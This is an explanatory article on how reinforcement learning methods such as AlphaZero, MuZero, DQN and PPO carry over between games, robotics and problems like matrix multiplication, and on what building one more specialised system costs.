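# Reusing reinforcement learning algorithms across games, robots and vision, and what a new specialised AI system costs

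## What carries over when a learning algorithm moves to a new task

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have used it to build programs that beat the best human players at Go, and controllers that make legged robots walk and drones race. The learning procedures are fairly general. One that researchers wrote for Go can also train a chess program, and much of the robot work uses a single algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimisation).

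Because the method is general and already exists, each further system could be cheap to build, depending on how much of the total work inventing the method accounts for.

### The learning loop on a small game

Noughts and crosses has all the parts of a reinforcement learning problem. The environment consists of the board, the rules and an opponent. At each turn the agent, the learning program, receives an observation (the contents of the nine squares) and picks an action (one of the empty squares). The environment applies the move and the opponent's reply, then returns a new observation and a reward. The reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw or for any move before the end.

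The policy is the function that chooses an action from an observation. A lookup table would be enough for noughts and crosses. Chess has roughly 10⁴⁷ positions, too many for a table, so the policy is a neural network instead. Learning then means adjusting the network's weights, which are its internal numbers.

The agent's goal is to maximise the return, which is the sum of all the rewards still to come, usually with later rewards counting for less:

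G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If the agent wins with its fourth move, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1, and with γ = 0.9 the return from the first move is 0.9³, or 0.729. With γ = 1, a win is worth 1 whenever it comes. The choice of γ can change how an agent plays. *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* (Straka, 2026) describes an agent for an online war game in which two players grow armies on a grid and fog hides most of the enemy's half. With γ below 1, a losing agent stalls because a postponed loss counts for less, and a winning agent takes needless risks to finish early, so Straka set γ to 1.

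The value function estimates the return that the agent can expect from a given position if it keeps to its current policy. Nobody supplies these estimates, so the agent has to build them up from play. A standard rule, temporal-difference learning, nudges the value of each position s towards the value of the position s′ that followed it:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Suppose the current estimate is 0.5, the next position has a value of 0.8, there is no reward, γ is 1 and the step size α is 0.1. The estimate then rises to 0.53. Over many games, the final results come to influence the estimates for the opening moves. The policy shifts towards moves that lead to better positions, but occasionally tries others in case they turn out to be good. The rule can be used on another task because it contains no reference to noughts and crosses.

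The kind of action a task requires can limit which algorithms can be reused for it. OpenAI's tutorial *Key Concepts in RL* distinguishes discrete actions, such as moves in Go, from continuous ones, such as the forces in a robot's joints. Some families of algorithms work directly with only one kind and would need substantial rework for the other.

In a two-player game, the agent also needs an opponent. In self-play, it plays against current or past copies of itself, so its opponents improve as fast as it does, and training can start from random moves without any human games. But an agent that plays only its latest copy may overfit to that opponent and cycle between strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. Straka guarded against this in a first version of the agent by using a pool of three earlier copies. Whenever the learner won more than 60% of its games against the pool, a new copy replaced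 the oldest. A later, much larger version dropped the pool and still became far stronger. Self-play only works for competitive tasks, so it can't help a robot learn to unload a dishwasher.

### Four things that builders can reuse

People who call a method "general" may mean the learning algorithm, the design of the network (the type and arrangement of its layers), the trained weights, or the software and hardware that run the training. Algorithm transfer means using the same learning procedure to train a new network from scratch on a new task. Weight transfer means starting the new task with a network already trained on other tasks or data.

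A learning algorithm can carry over to a new game even when the trained network does not. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which used one learning procedure, one network architecture and almost identical settings for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). A separate instance was trained for each game from random weights, producing three players that each played one game. A network trained for chess cannot play Go well, as Plaat (2020) points out in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on games and reinforcement learning. The two networks also have different input and output formats. The chess network takes in an 8×8 board as 119 layers of numbers and chooses among 4,672 encoded moves, while the Go network takes in a 19×19 board as 17 layers and chooses among 362 moves.

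Much smaller differences between tasks can also lead to training from scratch. For *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), researchers changed single rules of chess to see how the game would play, keeping the board and pieces the same. They used the same algorithm and hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate) for every variant, but trained AlphaZero from scratch each time, for a million steps.

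For the Generals.io project, Straka used an existing learning algorithm, PPO. The first agent's network design came from DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego, and the second agent's came from another Stratego program. Neither agent used those programs' weights. The first agent did start with weights from a network that had learned to imitate 16,320 human games and already played at about the level of the top 150 people, and reinforcement learning continued from there. Straka then rewrote the simulator to run about 10,000 times faster, and the second agent, which was trained from scratch, overtook the first.

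That episode makes it harder to explain why costs fall. A faster simulator or a better chip lowers costs for everyone, including someone who invents a new algorithm, so the saving does not count as a benefit of reusing an algorithm.

### What a project in a new domain still needs

Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024), in *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL*, argue that roboticists no longer spend their effort on the algorithm. Practitioners often run PPO on its default settings and work instead on the environment, which includes what the robot senses, which commands it can give, what earns reward, and how each attempt starts and ends. Published results tend not to show this work. According to the survey *Automated Reinforcement Learning (AutoRL)* (2022), designing the environment is usually the first problem in a new setting, yet many papers and the common benchmarks take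 it as given.

The per-task engineering falls under six headings, and the Generals.io project had to deal with all of them.

| Part of the work | What it involves | In the Generals.io project |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | A simulator or real setting that responds to actions | A custom simulator, later rewritten to go from about 3,500 to about 50 million steps a second |
| Inputs and actions | Turning a situation into numbers, and the network's output into moves | Layers for terrain, ownership and army sizes, hand-picked memories of what the fog now hides, and nine options per square |
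| Reward | A number that defines success | +1 for a win and −1 for a loss; the first agent also earned credit for land, armies and castles |
| Configuration | One complete choice of hyperparameters | Fourteen listed settings, most of them defaults or educated guesses |
| Training runs | Trials, then the full run | Small trials, then a week on four graphics processors |
| Evaluation | Measuring the result against a meaningful standard | Rated games against people and rival programs on a public ladder |

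Park and colleagues tested how much the hand-made parts matter by removing them one at a time from a set of standard simulated robot tasks and retraining. A humanoid with all its engineered features scored 7,554. Its score fell to 67 when its network had to command raw motor forces, without the engineered layer that translates its outputs, and to zero without the engineered observations. A robot hand's score dropped from 38,777 to zero when a sparse reward replaced its graded one. But training the hand on a single goal, instead of the many its designers had supplied, raised its score to 141,155. Some of the hand-made design in a respected benchmark was therefore hurting performance, which suggests that engineers make these choices by trial and error rather than by any reliable method.

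Board games are at the easy end of this range because their rules are exact, can be simulated quickly and define the reward. In some domains, the work of building a simulator can also be spread over several tasks. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) separates the environment (the laws of a simulated world) from the task (a goal set by a reward function). One environment can support any number of tasks, so a team that has paid for a good kitchen simulator can add a second chore for much less than the first one cost.

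### What one more system costs

These parts add up to a simple identity:

cost of one more system = environment + reward design + (number of training runs × cost per run) + evaluation + a share of the shared research

The environment term includes the cost of encoding inputs and actions. Most of the cost of configuration comes from extra training runs. The total is the marginal cost of the next system once the shared methods and tools exist.

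The last term is the cost of inventing the methods. A laboratory that developed an algorithm may want to spread that cost over everything it builds with the algorithm, but a newcomer who downloads published methods and code pays none of it. Straka paid nothing for PPO, two network designs and a trick for discarding uninformative training data. Straka then published the simulator and the agent, so later developers could start with even more. Some built on both, and by the time Straka's account of the project appeared, the agent had slipped from first to second place on the ladder. The environment term was also close to zero for these developers, but that saving applies only to Generals.io. Someone starting on a different game gets the algorithm for free but still has to write a simulator.

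The term in brackets is a product, and tuning makes it grow. Each configuration tested needs its own training run, and because results vary with the random starting point, a careful comparison repeats each run several times. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) worked with 61 old console games. Training on one game took a little under a week on one graphics processor, so a single pass through the whole set used about a GPU-year. When they combined two existing algorithms, the inherited value of one hyperparameter made training unstable, so they tried four other values on five games. Those tests took twenty runs, or up to twenty GPU-weeks, for one hyperparameter. Hardware has improved since 2019, but the number of combinations still multiplies with each hyperparameter added. Three candidate values for each of five hyperparameters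 give 3⁵ = 243 combinations.

Builders avoid most of this by trusting defaults or by tuning on a smaller version of the problem, but short trials can be misleading. Two of Straka's long runs differed in how far into the future the learning signal extended, and one setting led for the first 70 hours and then fell behind the other.

The terms also affect one another. Park and colleagues describe robot development as a loop in which engineers train a policy, watch it fail, revise the environment or the reward, and train again. A new reward therefore requires both an engineer's time and another training run. Spending more on one term can also reduce spending on another. Straka's first agent won too rarely to learn from wins alone, so it needed reward shaping, meaning intermediate rewards that guide learning towards the real goal. Once the fast simulator supplied enough games, the plain win-or-loss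 signal worked better than the shaped one, so the money spent on the environment made reward design almost free.

### What "superhuman" means

A system is superhuman if it is reliably better than the best humans at a stated task under stated conditions. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) grades systems by the share of people they outperform: competent (more than 50%), expert (more than 90%), virtuoso (more than 99%) and superhuman (everyone). On this scale, AlphaGo, the program that defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, is superhuman at Go but not competent at anything else.

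Many claims in the literature rest on a weaker standard. Atari researchers usually report a normalised score, on which 0% is random play and 100% is a fixed human baseline. That baseline is far below the best human play. Toromanoff and colleagues put the human world records on the same scale and got a median of about 4,400%. Rainbow, a leading algorithm of the time, had a median of about 200%, twice the human baseline. Measured against the records, its median was 4.2%, and it beat the record in two games. Later agents exceeded the usual baseline on all 57 standard games, and their developers called this superhuman. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) rejects the label because the baseline is too low, and also proposes comparing agents with world records.

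Whether a program counts as superhuman depends as much on the test conditions as on the opponents. Many Atari evaluations stop the game after 5 or 30 minutes, though people set their records over several hours. In Go, a program's strength depends on how long it searches before each move. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates that a copy of AlphaZero limited to 800 search steps a move would rank somewhere between the top 300 humans and slightly above all of them. Twenty times as much search added about 1,040 points on the Elo rating scale, enough to win almost every game against the weaker setting. The paper's main finding is that a Go program whose ordinary play is superhuman can still lose to an opponent trained specifically to exploit its weaknesses.

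The Generals.io agent meets the definition for one-on-one games. It won 199 games and lost 70 against the two highest-ranked humans, who knew they were facing a program. This evidence was easy to collect because the game has a public ladder with many strong players. The altered versions of chess had no champions or rival programs, so the researchers had to ask a former world chess champion, Vladimir Kramnik, to judge the play.

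## Self-play with search: from Go to other games and to mathematics

The best-known example of algorithm transfer began with Go. Between 2015 and 2019, DeepMind built AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero, giving each new program less knowledge of the game than the one before. All four combine neural networks with tree search, in which the program tries out possible continuations before choosing a move. MuZero learned Atari games as well as board games, and DeepMind has since used related programs to compress video, speed up sorting code and prove theorems.

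### AlphaGo and the human games it learned from

A Go position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no program can search every line to the end. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) used two neural networks to keep the search manageable. A policy network picked plausible moves, and a value network evaluated positions without playing them out.

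Training took several stages. The team first trained the policy network on 30 million positions from an online Go server, until it predicted the human player's move 57% of the time. They also built a cruder policy from small, hand-designed patterns of stones. It was right only 24% of the time, but it took 2 microseconds to choose a move instead of 3 milliseconds. The main policy network then played against earlier versions of itself, and reinforcement learning adjusted it towards winning. Finally, the value network learned to predict the winner from another 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game. (When the team trained it on complete human games, it memorised the results instead.)

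During a match, AlphaGo judged a new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a rollout, in which the fast policy played the game out to the end. AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. The search worked better with the policy network that imitated people than with the stronger one that had gone through reinforcement learning, presumably because people consider a wider range of moves. So the finished program still depended on human games.

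In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero without human games, starting from random play. The program took only the stones on the board as input, with no handcrafted features. It used one network for both policy and value, and it used no rollouts. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

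To test the value of human games, the team trained an identical network on them. This network started out stronger and remained better at predicting experts' moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours. Some of AlphaGo Zero's improvement came from changes to the network rather than the learning method. In a separate comparison, a newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. A player rated 200 points above an opponent wins 75% of the time.

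### From a position to a training example

AlphaGo Zero's network takes a position s and returns two outputs:

(p, v) = f(s)

Here p is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move, and v is a number between −1 and 1 that estimates the result for the player to move. The search uses both to run a set number of simulations, 1,600 per move in AlphaGo Zero and 800 in AlphaZero. Each simulation starts from the current position and works down a tree of continuations, at each point choosing the move a with the highest score:

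score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √(ΣN) / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through the move. P(a) is the network's probability for the move, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and ΣN is the total number of tries for all moves. Q(a) favours moves that have turned out well so far. The rest of the formula is a bonus that favours moves with a high network probability or few tries, and it shrinks as a move is tried more often. The value of c sets the balance between Q(a) and the bonus. In MuZero's version of the formula, c rises during the search, but only from 1.25 to about 1.29 over 800 simulations (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*).

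Take an invented position with three legal moves. After 16 simulations, with c at 1.25, the numbers might look like this:

| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The program therefore tries B in the next simulation. It picks the opponent's reply by the same formula, applied from the opponent's side, and continues until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The network evaluates that position once. Suppose the value is 0.6 for the player choosing between A, B and C. The program adds the position to the tree and updates every move on the path to it. B now has 6 tries, and its average rises from 0.30 to (5 × 0.30 + 0.6) / 6 = 0.35.

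After 800 simulations, the search might have tried A 200 times, B 560 times and C 40 times. Dividing by 800 gives the search probabilities π = (0.25, 0.70, 0.05). The network's first guess was A, but the search found B to be better. The program draws its move from these probabilities and plays on. If the player who made this move wins the game, the result z is +1. The program stores the position, π and z as one training example.

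Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its outputs were from the stored values:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + λ‖θ‖²

The (z − v)² term penalises a wrong prediction of the result. The sum over moves is smallest when the network's probabilities equal the search probabilities π, and λ‖θ‖² discourages large weights. If the network predicted v = 0.2 in the example, the first term would be 0.64. The sum over moves would be 1.09, and would fall to 0.75 if the network reproduced π exactly.

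The network learns to predict immediately what the search needed 800 simulations to find. The next search starts from better predictions and finds better moves, which become the next targets. Search still improves play at the end of training. After a longer, 40-day run, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it.

### AlphaZero: one set of settings for three games

AlphaGo Zero still relied on the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board gives an equivalent position. Its developers used this to turn each training position into eight and to average out the network's errors during search. The trick fails in chess because pawns only move forwards, so Silver and colleagues dropped it from AlphaZero. They also allowed for draws. The table lists what they changed between the games and what they kept the same.

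| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network architecture, search constants, learning rates | Same | Same | Same |
| Simulations per move in training | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Training steps | 700,000 | 700,000 | 700,000 |
| Input planes (layers of numbers the size of the board) | 119 | 362 | 17 |
| Encoded moves | 4,672 | 11,259 | 362 |
| Exploration noise (α) | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
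| Opponent | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero, after 3 days' training |
| Wins, draws, losses | 28, 72, 0 | 90, 2, 8 | 60, 0, 40 |

The exploration noise randomly adjusts the network's move probabilities at the start of each search, so that self-play sometimes includes moves to which the network gives a low probability. The team set the noise parameter, α, with a formula that lowers it as the typical number of legal moves rises. It was the only search hyperparameter they adjusted for each game.

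The input planes and encoded moves follow from the rules. In chess, the planes show where each type of piece stood in the last eight positions, along with facts such as whether castling is still legal. Designing the encoding doesn't seem to take much skill. When the team replaced the structured list of chess and shogi moves with a plain one, training was slightly slower and the final result was almost identical.

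For a board game with known rules, then, per-task engineering consists of writing a simulator and an encoding. This is partly because the settings came from AlphaGo Zero, whose developers had tuned the search by an automatic method, and the chess and shogi programs reused them without repeating that work. Each training run still used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate self-play games.

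The match results apply to the particular conditions of the match. Each program had one minute per move. Stockfish, the leading chess program, ran on 64 processor threads with one gigabyte of memory for storing positions, while AlphaZero ran on four of Google's chips.

### MuZero: a learned model in place of the rules

AlphaZero's search consults the rules for three purposes: to work out the position after a move, to list the legal moves, and to recognise the end of the game. MuZero replaces all three with a world model, a learned network that predicts what will happen next. It has three parts:

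- h turns the recent observations into a hidden state, s⁰.
- g takes a hidden state and a move, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state.
- f takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does.

The search is nearly the same as before, except that it uses g to move through the tree. For training, the program takes a sequence from a game it has played and applies g five times, once for each move in the sequence. It then compares the predicted rewards, probabilities and values with the actual rewards, the search probabilities and the later results. The hidden state only has to support good predictions, so it need not resemble a board or a screen.

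Schrittwieser and colleagues report that MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. On 57 Atari games its median score was 2,041% of the usual human baseline, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the best earlier agent, and it beat R2D2 in 42 of the games. (That baseline is the lenient one that Toromanoff and colleagues criticised.)

Moving to Atari took more changes than moving from Go to chess. The researchers had to handle points scored during play, whereas AlphaZero had only a final result. They added a discount factor and rescaled values inside the search, because scores reach only 21 in Pong but nearly a million in some other games. They also added layers at the front of the network to shrink the screen image, and cut the search to 50 simulations. These changes are general, and the researchers used the same settings for all 57 games.

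MuZero learns to play without being given the rules, but its builders still have to do some work specific to each game. They need a working implementation of the game to reject illegal moves and determine the winner, and they have to design the network's inputs. For chess, they extended the input history from 8 positions to 100 so that the network could predict draws correctly, which required knowing how chess games are drawn.

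MuZero also trained on 20 billion frames of each Atari game, or about ten and a half years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. A variant that reused old games used only 200 million frames, about 39 days of play, but its median score fell to 731%. In terms of the cost identity, MuZero spares the builder from supplying rules to the search, but the environment costs as much as before.

### Marcus's objection

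When Silver and Hassabis (2017) announced AlphaGo Zero, they described it as a step towards superhuman algorithms that need "no human input". Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, thought this was badly overstated. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2018) pointed out that the program had not learned its tree search from data, because people had programmed it. They had also chosen convolutional layers, which suit Go because they recognise a pattern wherever it appears on the board. They had supplied the rules and the shape of the board, and had chosen to exploit symmetry in Go but not in chess.

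Marcus contrasted this with DeepMind's earlier Atari program, which had no built-in rules and no tree search, and guessed that the Atari program would have failed at Go. A single system that could play both kinds of game would probably need more built-in machinery than either program had.

MuZero, published the following year, was such a system. It weakened the part of the objection about rules, because it played as well as AlphaZero without using the rules in its search. But it kept the tree search and the convolutional layers. When Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's search-based training with a standard method that uses no search, the program learned Ms. Pac-Man more slowly and finished with a much lower score. The prediction about machinery was also fairly accurate, since MuZero has a learned model and a way of rescaling values that AlphaZero lacked.

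Marcus, who was asking how minds and machines acquire knowledge, was right that these programs were not blank slates. But much of what their builders put in can be reused, and the cost of the next system depends more on whether the built-in parts are specific to one task. Tree search and convolutional layers existed before work began on AlphaZero's chess player, so they added almost nothing to its cost. The rules and encodings of chess did need new work.

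### Turning other problems into games

Many useful problems have no opponent and no winner. *Solving NP-Hard Problems on Graphs with Extended AlphaGo Zero* (2019) makes this point about combinatorial optimisation, the search for the best of a vast number of arrangements. AlphaGo Zero was designed for two players, so researchers must decide what counts as a position, a move and a score before they can apply it to these problems.

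DeepMind's researchers have adapted AlphaZero to several problems outside games. *MiniZero* (2023), a comparison of AlphaZero and MuZero, mentions matrix multiplication and sorting. DeepMind built AlphaTensor for the first and AlphaDev for the second. Another system, AlphaProof, works in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs.

| System | Position | Move | Score | What the team added |
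|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero for video compression (2022) | The video and the space used so far | A compression setting for the next frame | A win or loss against the program's own recent results | Competition with its own past results, in place of an opponent |
| AlphaTensor (2022) | An array of numbers showing what is still left to compute | One multiplication, subtracted from the array | −1 per move until only zeros remain | Sampling of moves, and artificial examples with known solutions |
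| AlphaDev (2023) | The code so far and the state of the processor | One more machine instruction | Correct output and speed | A network that reads code |
| AlphaProof (2024) | What remains to be proved | One step of a proof | A complete proof that Lean accepts | A language model, and millions of problems that software translated into Lean |

AlphaTensor depended on recasting the search for faster ways to multiply matrices as a game. The usual way of multiplying two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications of individual numbers, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it in seven. Each move in the game is one of these multiplications, so a shorter game is a faster method. For 4×4 matrices in arithmetic where all numbers are 0 or 1, AlphaTensor found a method with 47 multiplications, while the best known method had needed 49.

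The team created practice examples by working backwards. They added up random moves to make an array, which became a starting position with a known solution.

AlphaDev's routines for sorting very short lists went into a widely used C++ library. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated them into Lean.

In AlphaTensor, AlphaDev and AlphaProof, a computer can check answers quickly and exactly by doing arithmetic, running code or verifying a proof. This gives the search a dependable score, as the rules of Go do. Each team reused AlphaZero's loop of search and learning, but also had to invent a game and usually a new network, which is much more work than retraining AlphaZero to play shogi instead of chess.

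### Athénan: one method in many board games

Reuse across board games is now routine enough for one team to enter a whole series of competitions. In *The 2025 Computer Olympiad* (2026), Quentin Cohen-Solal and Tristan Cazenave of Université Paris Dauphine report that their self-taught program, Athénan, won nine gold medals at the 2025 event for game-playing programs. The games were Breakthrough, Clobber, two sizes of Hex, Lines of Action, Santorini, Surakarta, international draughts and backgammon.

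Like AlphaZero, Athénan learns from self-play and search, but it extends the most promising line of play to the end of the game and learns from every position in the search, not only those that occur in the game. It also has only a value network, so its developers don't have to encode every possible move for each task, as AlphaZero's policy network requires.

The medals are weak evidence of playing strength, because eight of the nine came from events with only two entrants and Athénan's developers organised the competition. Athénan's results against MiniZero, a program built on a variant of AlphaZero, are better evidence. The two met in ten games, and Athénan finished ahead in eight. MiniZero won the other two, Connect6 and Outer-Open Gomoku, and Athénan came third of three in both. Players in these two games try to line up stones, and MiniZero's developers had given it handmade features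 that describe threats. A general method was enough to win most of these contests, but game-specific knowledge could still help a rival.

### Where the method breaks

Hidden information is one obstacle. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that MuZero does not directly address games such as poker. Its search has to start from a known position, but a poker player can't see the opponents' cards. Good poker also involves bluffing at the right frequency, so the value of a bet depends on how the player would have acted with other hands. A search for the best move in one known position can't account for this. DeepNash, which plays Stratego, another game with hidden information, learns without tree search. Chance alone is less of a problem, as Athénan's developers showed by extending it to backgammon.

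Very large numbers of possible moves cause a different problem. The selection formula compares all the legal moves, and the network must give each one a probability. That works for the 11,259 encoded moves of shogi. In AlphaTensor's game for 4×4 matrices, a move consists of 48 numbers with five possible values each, so there are 5⁴⁸ moves, or more than 10³³. AlphaTensor's network therefore proposes a sample of moves and the search compares only those, so it can't find the best move if the sample doesn't include it.

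The method also needs far more experience than most real settings can supply. AlphaZero played 21 to 44 million games for each board game, running 800 simulations for every move. A computer can play that many games of Go, but nobody can run a physical robot or a factory that many times. A learned model such as MuZero's lets the program plan without a simulator, but the model still has to be trained on real experience.

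Finally, the score must give the program something to learn from. MuZero scored zero on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and 0.4 on Venture, where the human baselines are 4,753 and 1,188 points respectively. In Montezuma's Revenge the player must make a long series of correct moves before earning any points, so an untrained program that acts at random almost never receives a reward. Self-play in Go avoids this problem because one side wins every game, however badly both sides play.

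### Strong play and perfect play

Even in small board games with full information, self-play can leave persistent errors. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and Chomp, two games for which a computer can calculate the best moves exactly. In Chomp, players take turns removing a square from a grid along with everything below it and to its right, and whoever takes the top-left corner loses.

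The researchers ran 60 self-play games of Connect Four and 60 on each of two rectangular Chomp boards, and compared every move with the exact solution. Every one of the 180 games contained at least one mistake. In Connect Four, 79% of the moves were optimal, and the first error came on average around the second move. In Chomp, the share was 61% on the 9×10 board and 47% on the 10×11 board, and the opening move was wrong in every game. On square boards, where a simple mirroring strategy wins, the program played correctly in the sample games.

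A likely cause is that the program learns from opponents that make the same mistakes. In the Connect Four games, players went on to win from 14% of the positions that the solver counted as lost for them, because their opponents missed the chance to beat them. Training then labels those positions as good. The small scale of the experiment may also matter. Kong and colleagues did not vary the amount of search, and they warn against generalising beyond these two games. But mistakes can survive in much stronger programs too, since specially trained opponents have beaten superhuman Go programs.

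Adding the solver's best moves to the training targets helped, though unevenly. On the 10×11 Chomp board, all 60 games became perfect, but the program still chose a wrong move in 6 of 35 cases when it started from random positions. In Connect Four, the share of optimal moves rose to 85%, but there were still no perfect games. This remedy can also only be used for games that a computer can already solve.

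## One configuration for many tasks: DQN, PPO and DreamerV3

AlphaZero could keep most of its settings for chess and shogi partly because those games resemble Go in the ways that matter to a learning algorithm, such as ending in a single reward of 1, 0 or −1. Other tasks differ in the size and frequency of rewards, what the agent observes and can do, and how long an attempt lasts. A configuration that works for one task often fails on the next, so an algorithm that worked on many tasks with one configuration would avoid most of the tuning.

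### Why a configuration fails on a new task

Differences in reward size between games cause the most direct problem. Training commonly changes a network's weights in proportion to its prediction error. If an untrained network predicts 0 and the game gives 1,000 points, the error is a thousand times larger than in a game that gives 1 point, and so is the change to the weights. A step size small enough for the 1,000-point game would make learning in the 1-point game extremely slow.

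Reward size also affects exploration. Many algorithms add an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the choice of actions varied. A bonus of fixed size is negligible when returns are in the thousands, but it can outweigh the real reward when returns are small or rare.

Long tasks need a different discount factor from short ones. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its value, and a reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 0.004%, so it has almost no effect on the agent's behaviour.

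Specialised algorithms use very different settings. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) compares Rainbow, a common choice for Atari, with TD3, a common choice for simulated robots. TD3's step size is 16 times larger than Rainbow's, and its batches contain 100 examples instead of 32. Both algorithms compute their training targets with a delayed copy of the network, which Rainbow updates every 8,000 steps and TD3 about every 200.

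### DQN and clipped rewards

In 2015, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind trained DQN (deep Q-network), the program that Marcus contrasted with AlphaGo Zero, on 49 Atari games. They trained a separate network from scratch for each game, but all 49 networks had the same design and configuration.

The network takes in the last four screen images and returns a number Q(s, a) for each joystick action a. This number estimates the return from taking that action in situation s and choosing the best actions afterwards. Training moves it towards a target:

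target = r + γ max Q⁻(s′, a′)

loss = (target − Q(s, a))²

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next situation s′. Q⁻ is an older copy of the network, used so that the targets don't shift at every update. If the reward is 1, γ is 0.99 and the best next action has a value of 5, the target is 5.95. The rule is a form of temporal-difference learning that values actions instead of positions. DQN also stores its experience in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it, so it can learn from the same step many times.

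Scores differ enormously between Atari games, so Mnih and colleagues clipped every reward to the range from −1 to 1. This turned nearly every gain of points into +1 and every loss into −1, which let them use one step size for all the games. DQN reached more than 75% of a professional tester's score in 29 of them.

Clipping discards the size of the reward. In Ms. Pac-Man, a dot is worth 10 points and a ghost can be worth 1,600, but after clipping each is worth 1. The agent therefore learns to collect as many rewards as possible and has no more incentive to take a risk for a ghost than for a dot.

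The 49 games also had a lot in common, since they all supplied screen images and used the same joystick with at most 18 actions. Finding the highest-valued of 18 actions is easy, but a simulated dog in one robotics benchmark takes 38 continuous commands at once. Even three settings per command would give 3³⁸ combinations, or more than 10¹⁸. DQN's developers also still had to tune it, choosing the configuration through informal trials on five of the games and then reusing it for the rest.

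### PPO and the clipped objective

PPO, which John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2017, adjusts the policy directly and uses the same update for discrete and continuous actions. The policy network returns a probability for each discrete action, or a probability distribution over possible values for continuous actions.

The agent first collects a batch of experience with its current policy. For each action it then calculates an advantage A, which measures how much better the outcome was than the value function predicted. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely. Going too far on one batch is dangerous, because a damaged policy collects poor experience and may never recover. PPO limits the change by maximising the average of this quantity:

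min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

Here ρ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. With the common choice ε = 0.2, the clip function replaces any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2 and any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8.

Suppose the old policy chose an action with probability 0.20, the advantage is +2, and training has already raised the probability to 0.30. The ratio is 1.5, so the unclipped term is 3.0. The clipped term caps the ratio at 1.2, which gives 2.4. The minimum is therefore 2.4, and raising the probability further doesn't change it, so this example stopped affecting the policy once the probability passed 0.24. If the advantage is −2 instead, the two terms are −3.0 and −2.4, and the minimum is −3.0. Lowering the probability increases that minimum, so training can still reverse the change.

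Most versions of PPO also normalise the advantages in each batch, subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 then leaves the normalised advantages unchanged, and a large reward still counts for more than a small one.

PPO became a default because it makes few assumptions about the task and is fairly robust to its settings. Fujimoto and colleagues list team video games, drone racing and language models among its successes. They also say that it learns inefficiently from experience and can need extensive retuning of implementation details. It is inefficient partly because it discards each batch of experience after a few passes. This inefficiency matters less when experience is quick to generate, as it was with Straka's Generals.io simulator.

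### PPO in games with hidden information

Many researchers expected general methods like PPO to fail in games such as poker, where self-play can cycle between strategies, so they developed special algorithms from game theory. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) compared four of these algorithms with three general policy-gradient methods, including PPO. One of the four was R-NaD, the algorithm behind the Stratego program DeepNash.

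They used five games: Liar's Dice, and four versions of noughts and crosses or 3×3 Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. These games are small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. A player's exploitability is the average amount the best possible opponent would win against them, playing each side half the time. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock is as exploitable as possible, and one who chooses at random with equal probability has an exploitability of zero.

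For every combination of algorithm and game, the researchers tried 50 configurations with three runs each, then repeated the best five with ten new random starting points. The comparison took 7,000 runs and more than 345,000 processor-hours. The three general methods did best overall, with roughly equal results. R-NaD and an algorithm called NFSP matched them in a few cases, but the other two were mostly uncompetitive.

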